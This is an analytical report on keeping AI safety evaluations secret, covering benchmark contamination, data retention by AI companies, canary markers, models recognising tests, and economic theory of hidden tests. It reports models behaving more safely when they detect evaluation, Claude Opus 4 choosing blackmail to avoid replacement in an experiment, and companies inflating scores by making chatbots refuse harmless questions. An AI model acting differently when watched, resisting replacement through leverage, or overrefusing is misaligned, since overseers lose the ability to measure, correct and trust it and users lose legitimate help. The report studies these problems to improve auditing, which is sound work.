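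CAISI found some of the widest gaps between public and private test scores. It built a private coding test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The table compares PortBench with SWE-bench Verified, a public bug-fixing test that OpenAI had already stopped considering useful. The figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), except those for GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

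| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% |

These gaps don't prove that the Chinese companies trained on the public test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same two scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, has hardly any gap. The two tests also measure different skills, and PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Contamination could still explain part of the gaps, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

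CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but more like an eight-month-old model on CAISI's own set of tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which ones to publicise. Choosing the best of many tests makes a model look better than it is, much as choosing the best of many versions does. Test secrecy can't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also lagged on a public cybersecurity test, scoring 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%.

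### Do safety ratings inflate in the same way?

People who run safety tests often assume that scores rise when companies have seen the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), written partly by staff of MLCommons and Google, cites three studies (Singh et al., Xu et al. and Schaeffer et al.) to support hiding safety prompts, but none of them looked at a safety test. The paper also cites Xu et al. for strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, without mentioning that this finding was mainly about practice problems.

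Safety tests may be easier to game than mathematics tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models struggle to reproduce long solutions from memory. But a chatbot can often pass a safety prompt with a one-line refusal, and the same line works for thousands of prompts. A company could therefore raise its score by making the chatbot refuse anything that resembles the test. If the rater counts only harmful responses, it won't notice that the chatbot has also stopped answering harmless questions.

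Some safety scores, however, have little room to rise. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports pass rates of 92% to 94% on several public safety tests in Stanford's HELM suite, but only 67% on another, HarmBench. The high scores may already be inflated.

Training on safety prompts might also do some good. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained a model on ability tests and found that it improved by as much as 17 points on some tests it hadn't seen. If training a chatbot to handle 1,000 dangerous requests also helps it handle others, the company has made its product safer, even though it cheated on the test.

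There is little direct evidence, and it is hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested safety filters on both public and new prompts. One filter's accuracy was 57 points lower on the new prompts, while another's was only 6.5 points lower. But there were only 145 new prompts, and they differed in kind from the public ones.

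In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests. It refused none of 10 tasks that asked for similar help without stating a bad purpose. The 30 requests were private, so memorised prompts are unlikely to explain the refusals. A rater that used only openly malicious requests would have given GLM-5.2 a reassuring grade, and a company could earn that grade by training its model to refuse such requests. That possibility looks like a bigger worry for safety ratings than leaked prompts.

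MLCommons could help settle how much leaked prompts matter by publishing how far chatbots' practice results exceed their official ones, without naming any company.

### Telling gaming from improvement

A rater can't tell from a higher score on the original test whether a company has gamed the test. The invented figures below show what else the rater would need to measure. Cedar initially passes 78% of the 1,000 self-harm prompts and 60% of long conversations about self-harm, which the original test doesn't cover.

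| What Cedar's maker does | Original test | New prompts of the same kind | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| Trains on the test prompts | 99% | 80% | 60% |
| Publishes the luckiest of 27 equal versions | 81% | 78% | 60% |
| Trains only for short messages | 95% | 95% | 62% |
| Improves Cedar's handling of self-harm generally | 95% | 95% | 85% |

New prompts of the same kind expose memorisation and luck only if they are as hard as the old ones. In *CoEval* (2026), a model that had memorised 200 public science questions scored 100% on those and 74% on new ones. But the new questions were harder. A model that had not memorised the public questions also scored about 10 points lower on the new ones, so memorisation accounts for only about 16 points of the 26-point gap.

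A rater can avoid much of this difficulty by setting prompts aside at random before it publishes any. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) does something close to this, holding back 858 of its 1,865 coding problems to check for overfitting later. But the hidden problems come from different software projects than the public ones, so a gap in scores might partly reflect the projects. For tests with no hidden set, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing results across several tests to see whether scores on one rose suspiciously after that test was released.

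Neither method can distinguish the last two rows of the table, because in both rows Cedar gets 95% on the original test and on new prompts. The rater would also have to try the long conversations, preferably without telling Cedar's maker in advance.

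## Can a company recognise a test it has not been shown?

Withholding prompts before a test does not prevent a company from recognising them once the auditor sends them to its servers. Staff could read them there, an automated system could flag them, or the model itself could detect that it is being tested.

### What the company can keep

Encryption protects a prompt only on its way to the company, which then has it in plain text, as Trask and colleagues point out.

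By default, OpenAI logs the prompts and responses that pass through its developer interface for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It doesn't train on them unless the customer opts in. Some customers can get "zero data retention", a promise that the company will store nothing after it has replied. OpenAI has to approve each one, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* tells customers to contact the sales team to request it. An auditor that wants this protection therefore has to tell the company who it is.

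The promise also has exceptions, and they matter most for safety tests. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from particular customers, with written notice, if it needs to investigate severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged prompts. An auditor testing whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon has to send the kind of prompt that these systems are designed to flag.

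Auditors can also lose the protection of zero retention by accident. It does not cover OpenAI's service for running prompts in large batches or its hosted evaluation tool, both of which store material until the customer deletes it. Anthropic keeps batch material for 29 days.

A company may insist on keeping the prompts sent to its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, for which the company keeps prompts for at least 30 days. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. ARC Prize requires zero retention from every company whose models it tests, so it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

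Anthropic and OpenAI are both working on compromises. Anthropic temporarily offers eligible customers zero retention for their internal business applications, which may not include an audit. It is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's stored conversations and report only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI's staff wouldn't see an auditor's prompts, but they might learn that one account had suddenly sent hundreds of alarming ones.

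An auditor could avoid identifying itself by opening an ordinary consumer account, but it would get weaker promises about its data. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from these accounts and doesn't offer them zero retention. If the user allows training, Anthropic can keep new chats for up to five years, so an auditor should at least turn that setting off.

Even a promise without exceptions would be hard to check, because an outsider can't inspect every server for copies. ARC Prize accepts that some of its tasks may leak despite its agreements, and calls the set it uses for these tests "Semi-Private". It releases a new version of its test about once a year and compares models' scores on public and hidden tasks. If models have trained only on the public tasks, they should do relatively better on those, so a shrinking gap could mean the hidden tasks have leaked too. But in ARC-AGI-2, one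 version of the test, the two sets are about equally hard, so a model could show no gap either because it had seen both sets or because it had seen neither.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit can provide, and they think the top two aren't yet feasible. The auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Secure enclaves would reduce the need for trust. They are protected hardware that can run the test on the model without showing the test to the company or the model to the auditor.

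### What a canary can detect

Brundage and colleagues recommend adding canary data to a test. This can be a canary string, a unique marker such as a long random code. Developers who want to avoid training on the test can search their training data for the code and remove the files that contain it. If a model later reproduces the code, it was almost certainly trained on the test or on something that quoted it.

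A 32-character marker code works better in files on the web than in prompts to a live chatbot. Someone in distress wouldn't include such a code in a message, so it would reveal that the message was a test. The auditor needs a marker that looks natural.

Suppose the auditor in the self-harm example puts an invented street name in each of 20 prompts, choosing each name at random from ten plausible ones. A year later, it removes the names, shows the prompts to a new version of Cedar and asks which of the ten names belongs in each. If the new version never trained on the prompts, it should pick the original name about twice in 20 attempts. The chance of picking eight or more original names by luck is about 1 in 2,400.

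Eight matches would be strong evidence that Cedar had trained on the prompts, but wouldn't show how its maker got them. They might have come from the company's logs, or the auditor might have leaked them. Using different street names for each company would help identify the source.

Two matches would prove much less. Cedar may have trained on the prompts without memorising the street names, or its maker may have reworded the prompts first. A leak that leaves no trace might be too small to affect a score, but that is less reassuring for safety prompts, because a model can often pass them by simply refusing. A canary also cannot show whether the model recognised the test while taking it.

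### How often models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record to see whether the model classified it as a test or as real use.

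The main score is the chance that a model will rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 50%, and perfect recognition 100%. The 12 models scored between 76% and 89%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

A score of 89% still allows for many mistakes. As a rough illustration, suppose a model's ratings of how test-like conversations are form two equally wide bell curves, one for real conversations and one for tests. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of real conversations as tests, it would correctly flag about 54% of the tests. At the same error rate, a model that scored 76% would correctly flag only about 26%. If an auditor mixed 1,000 tests with a million real conversations, the model that scored 89% would flag about 540 tests and 50,000 real conversations, so about 99% of its flags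 would be wrong.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly. The results also depended on which real conversations the study used. All the models tended to find conversations written by Claude models more realistic than those written by other models, and a company's actual traffic may differ from the public records in the study.

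Researchers can also count how often a model mentions unprompted, in its written reasoning, that it might be in a test, and the rates vary widely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every version of the experiment. But Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming (secretly working against its developers' wishes). They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Some of this variation probably comes from differences between the tests, since a routine task gives a model less reason for suspicion than a dramatic story about betraying its developers does.

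These rates may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six models and found that all of them represented test prompts and real prompts differently, though this doesn't mean they all used the difference.

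### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model that notices a test may behave better than usual. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that sometimes recognised ordinary safety tests without any hint and then behaved more safely. Li and colleagues note that a model could also behave worse, if it concludes that nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences.

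One of the largest measured differences in behaviour comes from an experiment Anthropic published in 2025. Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant that could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference, because the runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

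Other experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which directly altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed how models behaved, including whether they complied with harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in open models. Its detailed analysis of behaviour covered only one model, so it is still unclear how inaccurate a typical safety score is.

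Even imperfect recognition could distort a rating substantially. Suppose a chatbot passes 95% of the self-harm prompts it classifies as tests and 70% of the rest. If it classifies 54% of the auditor's prompts and 5% of real users' messages as tests, its pass rate would be about 84% in the audit but only 71% in real use.

Some evaluators have decided that certain results aren't worth reporting. Anthropic said it left out full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often stated that it was in a test, and the company didn't trust the model's behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model for much the same reason.

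Models can recognise an artificial scenario the first time they see it, so keeping such prompts secret wouldn't have solved this problem. The auditor also has to make its prompts realistic.

### Companies that learned what the test looked like

Volkswagen deliberately built its cars to recognise an emissions test, whereas the models in the AI examples may have picked up the ability to recognise tests without anyone intending it. American regulators measured diesel emissions in a laboratory by running the car on rollers at a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car used its full emissions controls. In normal driving, it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

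The fraud came to light because researchers tested the cars outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, one of them by up to 35 times, though both had passed tests in a California laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. It admitted the cheating only after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

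Carmakers can also prepare for a known test without breaking any rules. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their cars, and most of the redesigned models got good ratings. In 2016 the institute crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger well enough to earn a good rating, and the Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor.

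The institute had published which side it would test, so carmakers knew which side to strengthen. The carmakers hadn't deceived anybody, and the institute had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that helped them improve more cars quickly. That was a sensible priority, since every car on the road has a driver. But a buyer who saw a good rating could easily have assumed it covered both front seats. The institute began rating the passenger side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it tested got good ratings.

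### Companies that learned who was testing

In March 2017, The New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify and avoid officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. Uber looked for people who often opened the app near government offices, and for payment cards linked to institutions such as police credit unions. Employees also checked the serial numbers of cheap phones on sale locally, in case officials bought them for undercover work. Suspected officials saw a map with imaginary cars, or no cars, and couldn't get a ride.

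Current and former employees told the newspaper about the tool and gave it internal documents. Uber defended the tool as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including some who wanted to harm drivers, but soon banned its use against regulators. The city of Portland, Oregon, found that Uber had used Greyball on 17 accounts over two weeks in December 2014 and blocked 29 ride requests from enforcement officers, who could have assumed that no Uber was available.

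Meta's case is closer to that of an AI company reading its logs. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and Japanese regulators had been searching it for scams. In December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents showing that Meta had identified the search terms and celebrity names people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads. Staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious ads they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads harder for regulators, investigators and journalists to find. Meta later included the method in a plan for dealing with regulators in other countries.

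Meta's spokesman replied that the company had removed these ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so users saw fewer scams. That helped users, but the regulators were using their searches as a sample of all the ads on Meta's platforms, and Meta had cleaned up the sample more thoroughly than the rest. Meta didn't need to be given a list of the searches, because they ran on its own website.

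### Treating everyone as a tester

Secrecy can also lead people to behave well all the time. In the United States, fair housing groups send people posing as renters to check whether landlords discriminate. The Habitat Group, a publisher of advice for property managers, recommended in 2022 that landlords treat everyone who contacts them as a possible tester.

A landlord who wanted to be polite only to fair housing testers would have difficulty identifying them. The Habitat Group's *Be Prepared for Fair Housing Testers* (2012) explains that local groups may keep a pool of trained testers and use each one only occasionally, so that landlords don't learn to recognise them. A manager who finds a caller's questions suspicious still can't be sure the caller is a tester. Testers may also look for small differences in treatment, such as a slower reply, so a landlord takes a risk by treating even one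 unpromising caller differently.

The guides recommend changes that would also help genuine renters. They advise landlords to keep an up-to-date list of vacancies, so that staff tell everyone the same thing, and to give each visitor the same information about rent and deposits. They also advise landlords to send their own undercover shoppers to the leasing office and respond to the findings with discipline, training or a clearer policy. Some of the advice is more defensive, such as keeping a record of each visit in case of a lawsuit.

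This is advice, so it doesn't show what most landlords do. The 2012 guide mentions an audit in Vermont in which 38% of the race-based tests favoured the white tester, so the possibility of a test evidently didn't deter everyone. Still, a company that sells such advice presumably has customers who worry about being tested, and the simplest way for them to prepare is to stop discriminating.

### What should an auditor hide?

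The cases support different kinds of secrecy. A tester can hide the test's exact items, its timing, or who is running it, and hiding the wrong one may achieve very little.

| Case | Would hiding the items help? | Would hiding the timing help? | Would hiding the tester's identity help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Yes, if the new test resembled normal driving | No, the software was always running | No, it tracked the driving conditions |
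| Crash tests | Yes, especially which side would be hit | No, carmakers design cars years ahead | No |
| Greyball | No, the test was an ordinary ride | Only slightly | Yes |
| Meta's ad library | Yes, if regulators kept changing their search terms | Only slightly, since Meta searched repeatedly | Only slightly, since Meta looked at popular searches |
| Rental testing | Less important, since testers ask ordinary questions | Yes | Yes |

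Hiding the test items helps most when the company has time to prepare for them. The crash-test institute could have published everything except which side of the car it would hit, and carmakers would have had to strengthen both. The self-harm auditor has the same reason not to announce its long conversations.

Hiding the timing of a test matters most when people can easily change their behaviour for a day. A leasing office that knows testers are coming on Tuesday can behave well that day. An AI company that knew the date of an audit could tighten its filters for a week, then loosen them to avoid annoying its customers.

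An AI auditor has a harder time hiding its identity, because asking for zero retention reveals it. One solution is to split the test. Suppose the self-harm auditor sends 800 randomly chosen prompts through an account with zero retention and the other 200 through ordinary developer accounts that the company can't link to it, using the same model and settings. If the chatbot's true pass rate is 78% in both cases, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about six percentage points only one time in 20. A larger gap would suggest that the company was treating the auditor differently, just as the gap between laboratory and road results exposed Volkswagen. The auditor would risk exposing the 200 prompts through the company's logs, and the comparison wouldn't detect a model that recognised the prompts themselves, since it could do so through either account.

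## When does secrecy improve behaviour, in theory?

Hiding test prompts stops a company from preparing for those prompts alone. The company might then prepare for everything the auditor could ask, or it might decide that preparing isn't worth the money. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in schools, policing and banking.

### Secret speed traps

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding drivers to work out whether schools should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover. Police can watch only some of the roads. If they announce which ones, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep the locations secret, drivers weigh the value of arriving sooner against the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting a patrol. They slow down everywhere if the expected fine is high enough, and otherwise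 speed everywhere.

An AI audit can work the same way. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 possible faults, the auditor can test for 100 of them, and each fault the auditor finds costs the company $10,000 in fines or lost sales. If the auditor picks the 100 at random and keeps them secret, each unfixed fault has a one-in-ten chance of being found, so it costs the company $1,000 on average. If the auditor announces the 100, each of those costs the company $10,000 if left unfixed, and the other 900 cost it nothing.

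| Cost of fixing one fault | Faults fixed if the test is secret | Faults fixed if the auditor announces it |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $3,000 | 0 | 100 |
| $12,000 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy works when a fix costs less than the penalty multiplied by the share of faults the auditor tests. Announcement works when a fix costs less than the penalty, which is a much easier condition to meet, but only for the announced faults. For secrecy to work on faults that cost $3,000 to fix, the auditor would have to test more than 300 of them or raise the penalty above $30,000. Lazear similarly concluded that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning difficult.

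The company prefers that the auditor announce the test, whether fixes are cheap or expensive. If each fix costs $500, the company spends $50,000 when it knows the test and $500,000 when it doesn't. If each fix costs $3,000, it spends $300,000 when it knows the test, and otherwise it fixes nothing and pays $1 million in penalties. An auditor therefore can't learn much about which policy is better from a company's complaints about secrecy.

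An auditor could also announce which group of faults it will test but keep the exact tests secret. If each fix cost $3,000 and the auditor announced that all 100 tests would come from a particular group of 300 faults, each unfixed fault in the group would have a one-in-three chance of costing the company $10,000, or about $3,333 on average. The company would therefore fix all 300, whereas it would fix only 100 if the auditor announced the exact tests. An auditor of self-harm responses, for example, might announce that this year's prompts will all be long conversations but keep the conversations themselves secret.

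Police sometimes concentrate their checks in a similar way. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that the best strategy for minimising crime can include intermittent periods of intense surveillance, since spreading the same officers evenly might deter hardly anybody.

Secrecy is more effective against AI faults than against speeding because a repair to a chatbot may last, while a driver has to slow down again every day. If the auditor returns every year with a new secret test, an unrepaired fault costs $1,000 a year on average, so a $3,000 repair pays for itself after three years. The repair might not last that long, because companies replace their models often and a new model can bring back an old fault.

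One repair can also fix many faults. Suppose better training would fix all 1,000 faults for $200,000. A company that expects $1 million in penalties from a secret test would pay for the training. If the auditor announced the 100 prompts and the company could patch each of them for $500, it would spend $50,000 on patches instead. Secrecy therefore makes general repairs more attractive than patches, and it can lead a company to fix its faults even when fixing them one at a time would cost too much.

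### Hiding the scoring formula

An auditor can also announce what it will test but hide how much each part counts. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies this approach. As Truong and colleagues summarise it, an employer tells a worker that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. This can work better than any published formula if the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which tasks come easily to them.

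Suppose a rater grades a chatbot on self-harm and violent crime, and the chatbot starts with the same score in both. The company that makes it has 100 days of engineering time. Each day spent on self-harm raises the self-harm score by 0.3 points, and each day spent on violent crime raises the violent-crime score by 0.2. If the rater announces that the two categories count equally, the company will spend all 100 days on self-harm and none on violent crime, which will raise the chatbot's overall score by 15 points.

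Suppose the rater will toss a coin to decide which category counts for three-quarters of the score and which for one-quarter. The same plan would raise the overall score by either 22.5 or 7.5 points. If the company instead spent 40 days on self-harm and 60 on violent crime, both category scores would rise by 12 points, and so would the overall score, however the coin landed. A cautious company might prefer the certain 12 points, but a company that cared only about the average would still spend all its time on self-harm, because that would raise the score by 15 points on average.

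A rater that knew self-harm was easier for this company could publish weights of 40% for self-harm and 60% for violent crime instead of using the coin. A day's work would then raise the grade by the same amount in either category. Alternatively, the rater could make the overall grade equal to the lower of the two scores. The company would then choose the 40–60 split, and the rater would need neither secrecy nor knowledge of how much work each category takes. For most safety ratings, that seems better than a random formula, since buyers could see exactly why a chatbot got its grade.

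### Secret bank tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests each year whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession. It uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. For years it published only a broad description of the models that predict these losses. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), it began in 2019 to publish more about some of the equations and to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still didn't reveal the models fully.

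*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) describes the dispute over the Federal Reserve's policy of keeping its stress-test models secret from banks. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued in 2016 that banks with full knowledge of the models would take risks the models didn't capture. Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly.

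Leitner and Williams analyse both concerns with a game. A bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one, and it knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis. The regulator has only an imperfect estimate of that performance, and it passes a bank that holds the risky asset if the estimate is above a pass mark. If the regulator reveals a passing estimate in advance, the bank buys the risky asset even when it knows the estimate is too optimistic. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider the risk of failing. For example, a bank that would gain $10 million by passing and lose $40 million by failing should buy the risky asset only if it thinks it has more than an 80% chance of passing.

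This caution keeps the bank away from many bad assets, but also from some good ones. Similarly, if a company can't tell which of its chatbot's responses to medical questions a rater will fail, it may make the chatbot refuse harmless questions too.

The regulator can reduce excessive caution by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, secrecy is always better than full disclosure. But partial disclosure, such as telling the bank only whether the regulator's estimate is above or below some cutoff, can be better still. They note in the published version (2023) that some disclosure may be best when banks have a high appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls aren't very costly.

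Full disclosure beats secrecy when the regulator has to apply the same pass mark to banks that differ enough. A mark low enough to reassure a nervous bank may do little to restrain a reckless one. AI raters usually apply one standard to every company, though a startup might lose most of its customers after a bad grade and a large company might lose few. This result may therefore matter more to AI raters than the general result in favour of secrecy.

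The Federal Reserve has since moved much further towards disclosure. In October 2025 it released detailed documentation of its models and proposed new rules, which its board approved by six votes to one (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The Federal Reserve proposed in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) to publish full documentation every year and invite comments on the imaginary recession and any important changes to the models. It argued that banks would understand how much capital each line of business required, plan better and perhaps lend more.

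Bowman (2025), the board's vice chair for supervision, supported the changes in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* and said they fulfilled a public commitment. Barr (2025), the dissenting governor, warned in a statement with the same title that disclosure would make the test weaker and less credible. He expected banks to game it and end up with too little capital.

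The Federal Reserve mostly kept its 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed comments (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). It adopted the final changes on September 30, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026), again by six votes to one. It will also average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The board publishes results each June, so it is too early to tell whether Barr was right.

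The Federal Reserve's decision is a limited guide for AI raters. The Federal Reserve can force banks to hold more capital, so banks have a strong claim to know how it reaches its results. It also collects detailed data from them, which could help it notice if they move into assets whose risk its models underestimate. A charity that sends prompts to a chatbot has neither that power nor that data.

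### Rewarding work on untested abilities

Unlike the auditor in the example based on Lazear's model, real auditors don't have a complete list of possible faults, and a company may know about problems that no auditor has thought of. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues study how a test can encourage the company to work on those problems anyway.

In their game, the auditor first publishes its scoring rule and its method of choosing tasks. The company then builds the model it expects to score best. Finally, the auditor chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

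| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | The set of all tasks that matter to the public |
| \|F\| | The number of tasks in that set |
| μ | The importance of each task to the public, as shares that add up to 1 |
| π̃ | The company's belief about how likely each task is to come up, also as shares that add up to 1 |
| B | The largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task |
| TV(μ, π̃) | The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π̃ |

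If an auditor publishes a fixed list of tasks, the company has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such list, there could be an unlisted task that makes the top-scoring model a bad choice for the public. This result describes the worst case, and work on the listed tasks may also improve performance on others.

Suppose the auditor draws one task at random from a private list. The company does best by maximising its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by π̃, the probability it assigns to each. If it suspects the auditor will use Spanish conversations, it has a reason to improve its model's performance in Spanish, even if the auditor has never thought of testing that. Secrecy can therefore help most when the company overestimates how much the auditor knows.

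Truong and colleagues measure the public's loss as the gap between the best possible model and the one the company builds, with each task weighted by its importance. They show that this loss is at most 4B·TV(μ, π̃), where TV is the total variation distance between the importance weights, μ, and the mix of tasks the company expects, π̃. Suppose short conversations carry 60% of the weight and long ones 40%, but the company expects an equal mix. The distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1. If scores run from 0 to 100, B is at most 100, so the loss is at most 40 points.

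A slightly different argument halves that limit. The company's model is the best possible under the company's own weights, so any loss to the public must come from differences between the two sets of weights. Those differences add up to 2·TV(μ, π̃), and each unit of difference adds at most B to the loss. The loss is therefore at most 2B·TV(μ, π̃), or 20 points in the example.

### How quickly a hidden test leaks

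A test with one task would produce very noisy scores. If the auditor averages k tasks chosen at random from a much longer list, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores from task to task. For a chatbot that passes 80% of pass-or-fail tasks, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The 95% margin is then about 11 percentage points either way with 50 tasks, and about 2.5 points with 1,000.

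But using more tasks also reveals more to the company. Truong and colleagues assume that the company sees the k tasks after each round and uses them to predict the next round. After t rounds it has seen kt tasks, counting repeats, and they put the public's loss at no more than 4B·kt/(kt + |F|). Here is that limit for 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed per round.

| Rounds | Tasks revealed | Limit on the public's loss |
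|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19B |
| 3 | 150 | 0.52B |
| 6 | 300 | 0.92B |
| 7 | 350 | 1.04B |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2B |

The loss cannot exceed B, because no two models can differ by more than that on any task. The limit is therefore useless from the seventh round onward. If we halve the constant, as before, it stays useful until the 20th round. The test might still encourage good behaviour after that, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

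The guarantee may be even weaker, because the theorem and its proof seem to make different assumptions about the company. Both assume that its initial beliefs match what matters to the public, and both represent those beliefs with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about proportions. In the theorem, the distribution's parameters add up to 1, so the initial beliefs count for as much as one observed task. The proof instead uses a total of |F|, which is 1,000 in this example, so the initial beliefs count for as much as 1,000 observed tasks. Truong and colleagues probably intended |F|, because a later proof in the same appendix also uses that total.

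After seeing 50 tasks, the company in the proof still gives its initial belief about 95% of the weight, while the company in the theorem gives it only 2%. For the company in the theorem, the limit on the loss would be 3.9B after a single round, which is too high to constrain it. A real company would probably learn faster than the one in the proof. If the first 50 prompts were all short messages in English, its engineers would be unlikely to need another 950 to notice the pattern.

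Leaks do lasting harm only if the auditor's tasks are unrepresentative. If the auditor tested everything in proportion to its importance, a company that learned the auditor's habits would also learn what the public needs. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors use complaints and incident reports to find and fill gaps in their tests. In their simulations, the loss rose for a while and then fell when the auditor did this, but kept growing when it never did.

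They also offer a rough formula for the best number of tasks per round, σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ), where ρ is the share of the test mix that the auditor replaces each round. With σ = 0.4, ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 possible tasks, the formula gives about four tasks. The margin of error would then be nearly 40 percentage points either way, too wide for a buyer to use the rating. The number is so low because the formula adds the variance of the score to the limit on the loss, as if a unit of each were equally bad.

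Auditors would gain more from replacing tasks faster, but this is hard work. Truong and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Auditors would avoid much of the trade-off if they could test a model without showing the company their prompts.

### Do AI companies fit these models?

These models all assume that the company cares about its score. Many AI raters can't fine anybody, and their grades may have little effect on sales. If each fix costs $500 and the auditor tests a tenth of the faults, the penalty per failure must exceed $5,000 to motivate fixes under a secret test, but only $500 if the auditor announces its prompts. A rater with little influence may therefore achieve more by publishing its prompts.

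Published grades can weaken the incentive further. In the earlier AILuminate example, a chatbot with 61 to 179 failures would get "Good". A company with 100 failures would gain nothing from fixing 20 of them unless it also cared about future tests or its users.

The company also needs some idea of what the auditor might ask, because a secret test won't encourage it to work on a problem it hasn't thought of. The auditor could help by publishing the broad design of the test.

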